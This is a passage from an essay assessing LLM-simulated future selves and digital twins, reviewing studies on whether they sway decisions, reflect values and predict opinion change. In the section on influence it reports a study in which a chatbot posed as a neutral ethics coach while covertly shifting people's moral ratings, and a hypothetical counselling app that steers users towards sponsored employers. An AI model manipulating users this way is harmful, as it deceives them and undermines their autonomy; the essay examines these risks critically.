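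The avatars did not measurably help people feel more settled about their decision than ordinary thinking did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in how much people's inner conflict fell, or in how much more in control or connected to their future selves they felt. The control group also felt more connected afterwards. The researchers suggest that avatars may affect what people decide more than how they feel about deciding. I think this is worrying for a tool meant to prompt reflection, because people changed their minds more often without becoming measurably clearer about the choice.

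### Whose values the older self expresses

If the prospective mother writes that in 30 years she hopes to have a close family and run her own department, the model will give her an older self who has a child, runs a department and is glad of both. A childless older self might run the department and have a close circle of nieces and friends. Both would judge their lives by what she cares about at 34. The program starts from her present values and has no information to estimate the average shift or the personal shift in the equation for change.

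The model can add things she didn't write. In the 2024 system, the opening prompts asked the older self to mention what it had and hadn't expected. Option C shows that a model can combine someone's interests in a new way. The model could even invent a future in which she stops wanting the department, though this would have the same weakness as the invented events in a digital life model.

The simulated older self can suggest a new path or an overlooked consequence, but it has no evidence about values the user doesn't yet have. She may still learn something from it about her current values. If she is bored by a happy account of running a department, she may realise that she wants the job less than she thought.

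Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that users thought their simulated older selves led different lives but had values and beliefs consistent with their own. The researchers suggest this may help combat the end-of-history illusion, people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change. I think it could easily make the illusion worse. The program built the older self from the user's present hopes, so the agreement between the two is no evidence that the user's values will last, but the user might take it as reassurance that they will.

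*Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) reports a similar concern about chatbots modelled on their users. One potential user feared an "echo chamber of negative thoughts". A simulated future self based on someone's hopes could create a more flattering echo chamber.

### Only good outcomes

Poonsiriwong and colleagues instructed the model to show how every option could lead to a good life. According to Science News, they did this because imagining negative futures can increase distress. That is a sensible precaution in an experiment on young adults, but it leaves out much of what makes a decision difficult. A woman deciding whether to have a child would hear from a contented mother and a contented childless woman, but neither would tell her what it was like to regret the choice or to care for a seriously ill child, so she wouldn't learn which life has the worse risks.

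The psychologist Anne Wilson told Science News that a chatbot could help people envision attainable goals, but could also reinforce unattainable fantasies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine possible harms such as unrealistic expectations, distress or confusion about identity.

Other designs include bad outcomes. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a study of 1,654 Americans, some participants received a letter about climate change from an imagined future child or stranger, describing one good future and one bad one. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote personal versions of negative futures with help from AI, and distant policy risks then felt closer to them. The researchers warn that the same technique could also make invented risks feel personally relevant. Adding bad outcomes would give the woman in our example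 a more complete picture, but they would be no more accurate than the good ones, however vividly they were described.

### Influence without prediction

The main objection to simulated future selves is that they may change what people want even if they don't predict it. A contented older self who chose option A promotes that option in the listener's own face and voice, even without recommending it. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* reports that the researchers kept the simulated selves from offering suggestions, and people still seemed to move towards the option they saw, although the evidence for single avatars is weak.

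Poonsiriwong and colleagues illustrate this danger with an imagined career-counselling app that has deals with certain employers and produces its most attractive future selves for jobs at those companies. Users would think they had made up their own minds. A developer with no commercial motive may still want to improve people's decisions. MIT News' *AI simulation gives people a glimpse of their potential future self* describes the 2024 system as aimed at "guiding young people to make better choices", which requires some view of which choices are better.

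Making a simulated future self less persuasive may also reduce its benefits. Albrecht and colleagues found that people who rated their future self as more persuasive had a larger increase in how connected they felt to their own future, with a correlation of 0.39. This doesn't prove that persuasiveness causes the benefit, since people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything about it more highly.

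These experiments measured choices and feelings, not changes in values. A participant who switched from law to medicine might have remembered a reason she already cared about. More direct evidence comes from chatbots designed to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach while trying to move people's ratings of an immoral act. It pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and the paper reports that the changes lasted. The simulated future selves had no such instructions, so their effect on values could be much smaller.

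They could also affect values indirectly. If a conversation helps persuade the woman to have a child, and motherhood then makes her less ambitious, the avatar will have helped cause a change it never predicted.

### Balance, disclosure and control

Poonsiriwong and colleagues reply that better design can protect people's autonomy. They recommend showing several futures by default, telling users that each is only one possibility, and letting users correct or regenerate anything that feels wrong. They also want developers to present the avatars as partners in reflection, not as advisers. Their experiment tested only the first of these safeguards.

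Showing both options spread the influence more evenly. Compared with the control group, moves towards A rose by about 13 percentage points and moves towards B by about 10.5. But about a third of the people who met both avatars changed their preference, more than in either single-avatar group. The researchers interpret this as deeper engagement with the decision. It could equally mean that two appealing stories unsettled people who had been leaning towards the better option. There is no way to tell from the experiment, because nobody knows which choices were better. Across the study, people who switched reported weaker intentions to follow through.

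Option C is harder to defend by appealing to balance. The participants in that group saw a positive future for every option, yet a fifth of them chose the one the system had added. Whoever decides which options to include can influence people even if the presentation favours none of the options. If the system offered our woman a third future as a foster parent, she might be grateful for the idea, but she couldn't know which other ideas it had left out.

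The evidence on disclosure comes mostly from political messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans, in which policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the message made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar result for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 when the chatbot carried an AI label and by 12.6 when it didn't, even though nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it.

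According to the same paper's title, disclosing an intention to persuade does reduce persuasion. This suggests that telling users a future self is a simulation may be the wrong warning, since they have just uploaded a photograph of themselves and already know. It might work better to tell them, truthfully in the case of these avatars, that the character was instructed to make the option look good.

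User control has a different weakness. Suppose the older self says that she stopped caring about promotions once her daughter was born, and our woman deletes this because it doesn't sound like her. She can judge only whether it sounds like her now. If she would change in that way, she has removed an accurate line. She can usefully correct facts about her past, but each correction to her future values will tend to bring the older self closer to her present one.

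### What the name "digital twin" suggests

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ask users not to mistake their simulations for predictions, yet call the simulations digital twins that have "lived through" different lives. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that the term "digital twin" encourages more trust than these systems deserve.

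In engineering, a digital twin receives a continuous stream of data from the object it represents. Annoni and colleagues say that a car's dashboard would qualify because sensors keep it up to date, but a static 3D model would not, however precise. Nobody can check an avatar of a 34-year-old woman at 64 the way engineers can check a turbine's twin against the turbine, because she has not reached that age.

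Annoni and colleagues consider three things that "twin" could mean for a person:

- On the behaviourist reading, the system's answers closely resemble the person's.
- On the representational reading, it also has access to the memories and experiences that make up the person's identity, and acts as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends.
- On the phenomenal reading, it also has conscious experiences like the person's.

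They conclude that current systems don't meet even the first standard. Their main evidence is an experiment with a model trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which experts and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell its answers from his. That model is several generations old, so a current one might do better. They also object that people change while a trained model stays fixed, so it is unclear which version of the person the model represents. Developers can partly solve this by adding new interviews or answers to the prompt, but only after the person has changed.

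Annoni and colleagues worry most about people in vulnerable situations, such as patients' relatives, who might defer to a "psychological twin" even when they have relevant information that it lacks. Too much trust could also undermine the aim of widening people's choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, based on research comparing an AI predictor with a random wheel.

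Researchers disagree on a better name. Annoni and colleagues see promise in describing the model as a role-playing system, because an actor can play someone convincingly without being that person. Cristina Voinea, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp prefer "AI SIM", short for "AI Simulated Mind". They think "twin" suggests a separate individual who is merely similar, and so understates how closely the system is meant to simulate one particular person. Annoni and colleagues think "AI SIM" would exaggerate the resemblance even more than "twin" does.

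Their claim that the label affects trust is plausible. They cite an experiment in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured social reform, while those who read about it as a "predator" favoured tougher enforcement. But they have no direct evidence about personalised language models, and call for studies of how users respond to different names. A new name alone may not do much, since people in the experiments on AI labels remembered the labels and were persuaded anyway.

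## Do predicted answers show what a person values?

Researchers usually score these systems on whether they give the same answers as the person they simulate. A high score is useful to our prospective mother only if her answers are good evidence of what she cares about, and people disagreed about whether answers are good evidence of values long before language models existed.

### Stated, chosen and reflective values

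The woman rates ambition an 8, which makes it a stated value, something she says matters to her. She also refused two promotions to stay near her friends, which suggests that friendship is a chosen value, something she gave up other things for. A reflective value is one she would still hold after thinking it through, including any mismatch between what she says and what she does.

Those who trust answers can argue that only she knows the reasons for her choices. She may have refused the promotions because she loves her friends, because she disliked the new manager or because she was afraid of failing, and the refusals look the same in each case. Choices also depend on the options available. Someone who has never had the money to travel may value travel a great deal, and many people care about things they will never get to decide, such as whether their country has the death penalty. A two-hour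 interview gives a person time to explain both her reasons and the values she has had no chance to act on.

The argument for judging values by choices rather than answers is that a questionnaire doesn't make a person give up one value for another. She can rate loyalty, wealth, ambition and autonomy all at 9. Her answers may also reflect a wish to look good to the researcher or to herself. If she is offered a promotion in another city, she has to choose between her career and staying near her friends, and her decision shows which mattered more to her at the time.

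But people also make choices they disown. A smoker who wants to quit buys cigarettes every day, and it would be odd to conclude that smoking is among her deepest values. This is the argument for judging values by what people endorse after reflection, rather than by their weak-willed choices or hasty answers. But nobody can observe a reflective value directly. Researchers have to ask the person again after she has thought about it, and her conclusion may depend on who helped her think.

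A value in the full sense has to pass both tests, choice and reflection. The dispute is therefore about how far answers can replace evidence of both. Researchers have tested simulations against people's choices, at least on a small scale, but the studies below did not ask anyone to reconsider an answer.

### Five games for real money

Park and colleagues had their participants play five short games that economists use to study generosity, trust and cooperation. They told participants that one of the games would determine a bonus of up to $10.

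In the public goods game, four people each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and share it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $8. If our woman keeps her $4 while the other three contribute all of theirs, she gets $10 and they get $6. Every dollar she contributes earns her only 50 cents, so she always earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most when everybody contributes everything.

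The simulations predicted what each participant would do in all five games. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full range of possible choices. It also gives the correlation between predicted and real choices across participants, calculated within each game and then averaged over the games.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error | Correlation across people |
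|---|---|---|
| Sample mean for everyone | 0.28 | none |
| Demographics | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Interview | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| The person, two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The interview and survey answers, which helped so much in predicting attitudes, did not reduce the error here. The differences between the simulations are too small to be statistically reliable, and no simulation did clearly better than predicting the mean for everyone. The record did help a little in ranking people by generosity, but the correlation was very weak, at 0.11.

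The simulations were also wrong on average, putting 56% of their money into the common pot when participants put in 74%. Park and colleagues call this kind of error hyper-rationality, because the simulated people choose the highest-earning option more often than real people do. The researchers worked out which choice would have earned a player the most in each game, given what the other participants did, and measured how far the simulations leaned towards it. The simulations leaned that way by 0.042 with demographics and 0.043 with the full record. Participants' own choices moved by only 0.013 in that direction over two weeks.

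Most of that lean comes from the public goods game. The trust game doesn't fit the label, because the simulations were too cautious to maximise their earnings. In that game, one player receives $3 and can send any of it to a second player, who gets three times the amount sent and decides how much to return. The second players returned 47% of what they received on average, so every dollar sent brought back about $1.41. Sending everything was therefore the most profitable choice, but the simulations with the full record sent 52%, compared with 68% for real people.

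A simpler explanation for both games is that the simulations stayed close to Claude's defaults, however much they had to read. With no information about the person, Claude contributed half in the public goods game and sent half in the trust game. The record made a real difference only in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate. Claude always cooperated when it knew nothing about the player, and nearly always when it had only demographics. With the full record it cooperated 70% of the time, close to the participants' 64%.

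### Too selfish, then too generous

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' records and game choices, which lowered its error on new people to 0.24 but didn't fix the problem. The model had predicted that people would be less generous than they were, and now it predicted that they would be more generous, putting 90% of the money into the common pot and sending 90% in the trust game. It also predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

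A model can reduce its average error this way without learning anything about individuals. Suppose six people out of ten contribute all $4 and the other four contribute $1. Predicting the mean, $2.80, for everyone gives an average error of $1.44. Predicting $4 for everyone is exactly right for six people and off by $3 for the other four, so the average error is only $1.20. The Qwen model trained only on demographics made the same prediction for every participant in all five games, yet its error was 0.25, lower than any simulation's in the table.

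This result is serious for anyone who wants to use a twin to learn a person's values, because it comes from the only part of the study with real money at stake. A two-hour interview about someone's life barely helped predict whether that person would share the money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values become behaviour when money or reputation is involved. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among relatively self-interested people than among others. For example, two women could both tell an interviewer that generosity matters to them, but only one of them might give when nobody will know.

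The games are not a pure measure of values either. A woman who keeps her $4 may be selfish, or she may expect the other three to keep theirs and not want to be the only one who pays. A researcher would have to ask her which it is.

### Choices that look like mistakes

Some of people's choices don't seem to follow from any value they would defend. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether digital twins show the same pattern in their answers. They looked for 16 effects in the twins' answers to the judgement problems in the Twin-2K-500 dataset and compared the results with the participants' own.

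The number of effects the twins reproduced depended heavily on the model. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced 5, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b 6 each, two versions of DeepSeek V3 7 each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 11. Overall accuracy varied much less, from 67.8% to 72.0%. The two DeepSeek V3 models were the most accurate, and V4-Flash came fourth. A twin can therefore predict individual answers well and still fail to reproduce many of the effects seen in people's choices.

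One problem concerns omission bias, the tendency to think that causing harm is worse than allowing as much harm, or more, by doing nothing. Suppose a disease will kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it will kill 5. Vaccinating halves the risk, but many parents would refuse because they would feel responsible for a death the vaccine caused. In the vaccine problem Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse. Among the twins, 0.2% refused with Gemma or Qwen, 5.3% with gpt-oss-120b, and 1.3% and 9.4% with the two DeepSeek V3 models.

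If the woman would refuse the vaccine, her twin would almost certainly predict her answer incorrectly, but it is less clear whether it would be wrong about her values. She might look at the numbers again, decide that she had been thinking about her own guilt instead of the child's safety, and accept the vaccine. In that case the twin would have predicted her reflective value by accident. Or she might insist that a parent must not do anything that could kill her child, even to reduce the overall risk. Some moral philosophers defend principles of this kind, and a twin that considered only the overall risk would misrepresent her values. The refusal rates don't measure how many people are in each position.

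Another problem in the set tested whether wording changes people's choices. People often prefer a safe option when a researcher describes the outcomes as gains, and a gamble when the researcher describes the same outcomes as losses. Someone whose answer changes with the wording has not revealed a settled value in either version. The participants showed this framing effect, but the DeepSeek twins were equally averse to risk under both descriptions. When guessing uncertain outcomes, every model always picked the likelier one, which is the best strategy, but only 30% of people did.

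All of these problems are hypothetical (nobody in the study had to vaccinate a child, for example), so even the human answers are only what people say they would do.

### Tastes

Tastes matter less than values, but people often acquire both through exposure. Few people can tell whether they will love opera before they have heard much of it, and some come to like it only after years of listening. If models are poor at simulating tastes, they may also be poor at simulating other things people learn to care about through exposure.

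In *Tastes without distinction*, a separate team (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large American survey from 2012 that asked people which of 17 kinds of music they liked to listen to. They described each of 9,249 respondents to three models by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, income, and urban or rural residence. They generated 60 simulated people for each real one, 554,940 in total. The table shows the percentage of people who liked each of several genres.

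| Genre | Real people | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 61 | 45 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Average of all 17 | 24 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

Real people liked about four of the 17 genres, and the simulated people liked seven or eight. The excess was largest for music that rarely reaches the charts.

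The simulations also failed to reproduce which tastes go together. For every pair of genres, Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one was linked to liking or disliking the other. The strengths of these links in the simulated data were almost uncorrelated with those in the survey (a correlation of 0.06). For instance, a taste for blues was quite strongly linked to a taste for classic rock in the survey, but the link nearly disappeared in the simulations. The average strength of the links was about right, so a researcher who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

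Stereotypes seem to have taken the place of missing information. In the survey, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar men to enjoy Broadway musicals, but in the simulations the difference was about 56 points. Women were also about 5 points more likely to enjoy country music, which fits no stereotype, and in the simulations that difference shrank to less than 1 point. Income was almost unrelated to liking classical music in the survey but clearly related to it in the simulations.

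Ma and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training a model to be agreeable may make it answer yes too often. The internet also has many remarks about culture, such as that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but much less about what a representative group of people listen to. They expect simulations to get worse the more a subject concerns what people do rather than what they argue about. This would explain why models are better at politics than at music, but the researchers haven't tested it.

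The same could be true of motherhood, which people write about a lot. A model may have learned what people say about mothers, such as that they stop caring about promotions, without having learned how mothers' priorities fit together. This is only an analogy, and the music results are themselves limited because the models are old, the simulations were given only demographics, and the real data show what people said they liked rather than what they played.

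### How far the defenders' replies go

Defenders can reply that a single game is a poor test because people often choose differently when they play it again. Among 200 participants whose simulations Park and colleagues ran twice, people made the same game choice two weeks later only 53% of the time, compared with 80% for survey answers. If a choice reveals a lasting value, it should be at least as stable as a survey answer, but the game choices in this study were much less stable.

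People's inconsistency explains part of the error. We shouldn't expect any simulation to get far below the 0.21 that people managed themselves. But when Park and colleagues corrected the correlations for inconsistency, the interview simulation's correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. On survey questions with ordered answers, the corrected correlation was 0.66. Inconsistency also can't explain the errors in the averages, because random changes of mind largely cancel out over a thousand people. It also can't explain why almost no twins refuse the vaccine when nearly half of people do.

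They can also reply that simulations need better records. This is a good answer to the music results, because the simulations of listeners used the kind of thin description that defenders of detailed records reject. Someone who had talked about her album collection for ten minutes in an interview would be much easier to simulate. It is a weaker answer to Zhang and Ma, whose twins came from a dataset with hundreds of answers per person, and it doesn't answer the game results, because those prompts already included the interviews and surveys.

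For the games, Park and colleagues propose adding records of what people do. They cite earlier work, which two of them took part in, on a model that predicted a person's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use. They also suggest asking people how they would divide money between themselves and someone else, which could help identify who is generous when no one is watching. Those questions are hypothetical, so the answers would still be stated attitudes, though ones closer to the behaviour in the games.

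A record of behaviour seems the more promising addition. The woman's calendar, spending and job history would show the two promotions she refused and how many evenings she spends with friends. Her twin might predict her next choice better with these records than from her interview alone. Nobody has yet shown that they would improve its predictions in the games. Even if they did, the twin would be predicting the values shown by her choices, and she might wish she had chosen differently.

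### From a correct answer to a value

If a person's simulated twin correctly predicts that she will rate ambition at 8, it has reproduced how she describes herself. That may be nearly all there is to know about an attitude that people act on mostly by stating it, as they do when voting. For ambition, how useful the prediction is also depends on how well her answer reflects what she cares about.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. If the twin has no clue to people's values except what they would say about them, then:

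correlation of predictions with values = correlation of predictions with answers × correlation of answers with values

If a simulation's predictions correlate 0.6 with people's answers, and those answers correlate 0.5 with their values, the predictions would correlate only 0.3 with their values. The 0.5 is hypothetical, because nobody has a direct measure of values to compare answers with. But unless answers reflect values perfectly, the simulation will be worse at predicting values than its test score suggests.

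A twin could avoid this limit if its record contained evidence that the woman overlooked in her own answer. Her interview might mention the promotions she refused, and the model might infer that ambition matters less to her than she thinks and answer 5. Researchers would count that as an error of 3 points. But if someone then pointed out the refusals to her and she agreed that 5 was nearer the truth, the twin's answer would have described her value better than her own did. Park and colleagues' instruction to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would" discourages such a reply, and the usual scoring penalises it.

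## Does accuracy about present answers carry over to change?

The woman's twin may correctly predict that she rates ambition at 8 today, but that helps her decide whether to have a child only if the twin can also predict how the rating would change if she had one. That change combines the average shift with her own departure from it, and a simulation could predict one well and the other badly. Researchers have begun to test both, though with events much smaller than a birth, such as reading a few paragraphs about climate change.

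### Predicting which messages work best

The best evidence for optimism is about average shifts. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 past US experiments with almost 120,000 participants in total. According to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, the team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with each experiment's messages and survey questions, and had it estimate how those people would answer under different conditions. They compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

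GPT-4's predictions of how much each message would change people's answers were strongly correlated with the actual changes, and it could often distinguish messages with large effects from those with small ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so its predictions evidently contained information that the human forecasts lacked. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

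It was much worse at judging the size of the effects, which it estimated at about twice their real size. This hardly matters to a health department that only needs to know which of two vaccine leaflets works better, but it matters a lot to our prospective mother. If first-time mothers lower their ambition rating by 1 point on average, a simulation that doubled the shift would predict a 6 for a woman who starts at 8, when the correct average shift would give 7.

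Park and colleagues found the same combination of good ranking and bad sizes. Their participants took part in five short experiments from published research, including one on how people assign blame depending on whether an act seems intended and one on how fairness affects emotions. The simulations of those participants then took part in the same experiments. The researchers measured each effect as Cohen's d:

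d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The real effects in the five experiments ranged from 0.04 to 0.90, and the effects in the simulations with the full record correlated 0.92 with them. Because there are only five data points, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Using the full record also made little difference to the correlation. Simulations based on a participant's short self-description, on the interview alone or on survey answers alone all had correlations between 0.91 and 0.94.

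The record did improve the estimates of effect size, although they were still far too large. Demographic simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and full-record simulations by a factor of 4.9. Part of the inflation occurs because simulated answers vary too little. Suppose a message moves real people by 0.5 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 2, so the effect size d is 0.25. If the simulated people also move by 0.5 points but their answers have a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.5, twice the real figure.

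Dividing the estimates by a fixed number would correct the exaggeration only if it were consistent, and its size differs across these studies. Division also can't remove an effect that appears in simulations but not in people. In one of the five experiments, the human effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The simulations based on demographics produced a statistically significant effect of 0.23, and those based on survey answers produced one of −0.16. Only the simulations that included the interview correctly showed no significant effect.

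The two studies are not independent, since the sociologist Robb Willer worked on both. Both also mostly tested short texts followed immediately by a few questions. Still, they are good evidence that language models contain useful information about average shifts of this kind.

### How accurate answers can hide inaccurate effects

People who build simulations often cannot check the effects they predict, because nobody has run the experiment yet. Instead, they check whether the simulated people give realistic answers, and hope that the effects will be realistic too. A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Its figures are average support for a policy, from 0 to 100, in a group that read a message and a group that didn't.

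| | No message | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Simulation B | 61 | 65 | 4 |

Simulation B's answers are much more accurate, off by 1 and 3 points, while simulation A's are off by 10 both times. But simulation A gets the effect exactly right, because its two errors are the same and subtracting one average from the other cancels them. Simulation B's estimate of the effect is twice the true size. Most messages change people's answers only slightly, so even small errors in the answers can be as large as the effect.

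Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries each received one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. One intervention was a statement that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. Another presented evidence that more and more people are concerned about climate change. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees, up to eight, that participants got planted by completing a work task.

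Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small, older models. Each prompt gave one participant's age, education, possessions, politics and estimate of how many climate scientists agree. For people who had received an intervention, the prompt also contained the text they had read. For comparison, Li and Ji predicted the same answers from the same facts with two kinds of regression. Both columns show average errors on a scale from 0 to 100.

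| Predictor | Error in answers | Error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 23.0 | 4.4 |
| LASSO, which drops weak predictors | 23.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 |

The language models were nearly as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors on effects were about twice as large.

How bad this is depends on how Li and Ji fitted the regressions, which they describe in two ways. According to their methods section, they fitted a separate regression for each intervention, using people who had received it. The regressions would then have learned from the effects they were supposed to estimate, so it is unsurprising that they beat models without such data. According to a supplementary table, they fitted the regressions to everybody's records together, using only background facts. Such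 a regression predicts the same answer for a person whichever text she reads, so it predicts almost no effect for any intervention. In that case, the language models did twice as badly as a prediction that no intervention has any effect.

Dividing the participants by country and intervention leaves about 80 people in each group, so the measured effects are partly due to chance. No predictor could have brought the error in predicting them close to zero.

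### Choosing a prompt by its answers

Researchers who build simulations usually try several prompts and keep the one that works best. Li and Ji copied this process with 5,093 people from the group that received no intervention, so they could check the prompts against people's answers but not against intervention effects. They then tested two of the improved prompts on everyone.

One prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country who had received the same intervention. With these examples, all three models predicted answers more accurately than with any other prompt in the full test. But their errors in predicting the interventions' effects grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, the error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 points with Claude.

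The other prompt had the model infer the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting any answers. This did not consistently make the predicted answers more accurate, but it reduced the errors in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. A researcher who could check only the answers would have chosen the prompt with examples, which made the predictions of effects less accurate.

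Li and Ji repeated the comparison with two other climate experiments. In both, the prompt that started from values produced the least accurate answers but predicted effects most accurately. In the experiment covering 12 countries, it reduced the error on effects from 26.5 points with the basic prompt to 4.3, while adding examples reduced it only to 19.3. Prompts that produce more realistic answers therefore don't always predict effects worse, but realistic answers are a poor guide to which prompt will predict effects best.

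Accuracy in predicting a country's answers is also a poor guide to accuracy in predicting effects there. Across the 62 countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in predicting effects was only 0.10. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini predicted answers best, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten where it predicted effects best.

### What people say and what they do

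The largest errors were in tree planting, the one outcome that measured behaviour. The simulated participants acted on their beliefs much more reliably than the real ones did. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees they got planted was only 0.11. In the simulations by GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with examples and 0.75 with the prompt that started from values.

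Li and Ji suspect that the model bases its predictions of what people will do partly on what they are likely to think. To investigate, they rewrote some of the interventions. When they reversed the argument about scientific agreement, so that the text blamed natural cycles for climate change, the model's overestimate of the text's effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as one would expect. The overestimate of its effect on tree planting rose by 3.5 points when they removed the persuasive content and fell by 1.3 points when they reversed it, so the predictions about behaviour did not consistently follow the argument.

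Li and Ji also tried adding a reminder that attitudes and behaviour are distinct and that the model should infer them separately. This made the predicted effects on tree planting less accurate for all three interventions they tested, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. The link between attitudes and behaviour can't be the whole problem, because predictions of effects were most accurate with the prompt that produced the tightest link. Li and Ji conclude that the models also fail to capture how a particular intervention changes what people do.

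A real mother might say ambition matters less to her now and still accept a promotion because she needs the money. If language models link attitudes to actions too tightly, a simulated mother in a digital life model who says the same thing will tend to turn the promotion down, and the program will store the refusal as a memory that shapes her later decisions.

In one intervention, which came a little closer to an experience than reading a message does, participants imagined their lives in 2030 and wrote a letter to their present selves about what they wished they had done about climate change. Li and Ji report that the models estimated the effects of such exercises less accurately than those of messages about what other people think and do. The researchers suggest that participants draw on lived experience that is missing from the text of the intervention. If that is right, the problem should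 be much worse for parenthood, where nearly everything that changes a person is missing from the text.

These results may not generalise far, because the models were small and out of date when Li and Ji published, the profiles contained little detail, and all three experiments were about climate change. A current model given a two-hour interview might estimate effects much better. But the arithmetic applies to any model, and more accurate answers alone would not show that its estimates of effects had improved.

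### Predicting who will change

The experiments so far test only the average shift. To measure how each person shifts, researchers have to question the same people before and after an event. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this with 391 people in Britain.

Participants gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read three comments on each subject from a debating forum on Reddit, gave their opinions again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after answers.

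For each pair, the researchers gave six language models the participant's starting opinion, familiarity with the subject, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same comments. The models then predicted the second answer. The table shows the average difference between real and predicted answers, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the average size of the errors regardless of direction.

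| Model | Average difference | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The middle column compares average shifts, because each real person and the matching simulation started from the same opinion. On this measure, five of the six models did not differ significantly from people. This makes the models look somewhat more accurate than they were, since errors on one subject partly cancelled errors on another. The last column also depends on individual shifts, and the models rank differently on it. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors about individuals.

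An average error of 0.64 points is hard to judge without a baseline. The obvious baseline is to predict that nobody changes their mind. Its average error would equal the average size of people's actual changes, because it misses each person by the amount they changed. Pohl and colleagues plot that average, but their main results don't compare it with the models' errors. If people changed by less than 0.64 points on average, predicting no change would have been more accurate than all six models.

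A simulation could easily do worse than the assumption of no change, because the simulated people changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts. If seven people out of ten keep their opinion and the other three each move by 2 points, assuming no change gives an average error of 0.6 points. A simulation that moves those three people in the right direction, but by only 1 point each, and also moves four of the others by 1 point has an average error of 0.7. Its error is larger even though it predicted a change for everyone who really moved. Losing this comparison would therefore not prove that a model cannot predict who will change at all.

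The comment rankings are clearer evidence that a model captures very little about the individual. Pohl and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the model's prediction for that person, using a score that is 1 when the orders match, −1 when they are reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. The six models' average scores were between −0.04 and 0.02. The models mostly ranked the same comments as convincing whichever person they were simulating, but real people disagreed about which comments were best. If a model can't predict which arguments a person will find convincing, it probably can't predict why that person's change differs from the average.

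The information about each person was part of the problem, because demographic details and personality scores did little to predict who changed their opinion in the human data. The main predictors were the topic, how familiar the person was with it, and their starting opinion, which matters partly because someone who already strongly agrees can only move down the scale. Removing the demographic and personality details from the prompt made no consistent difference to the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way. A detailed interview might contain better clues, such as a story about a relative who took Ozempic, but they didn't collect interviews.

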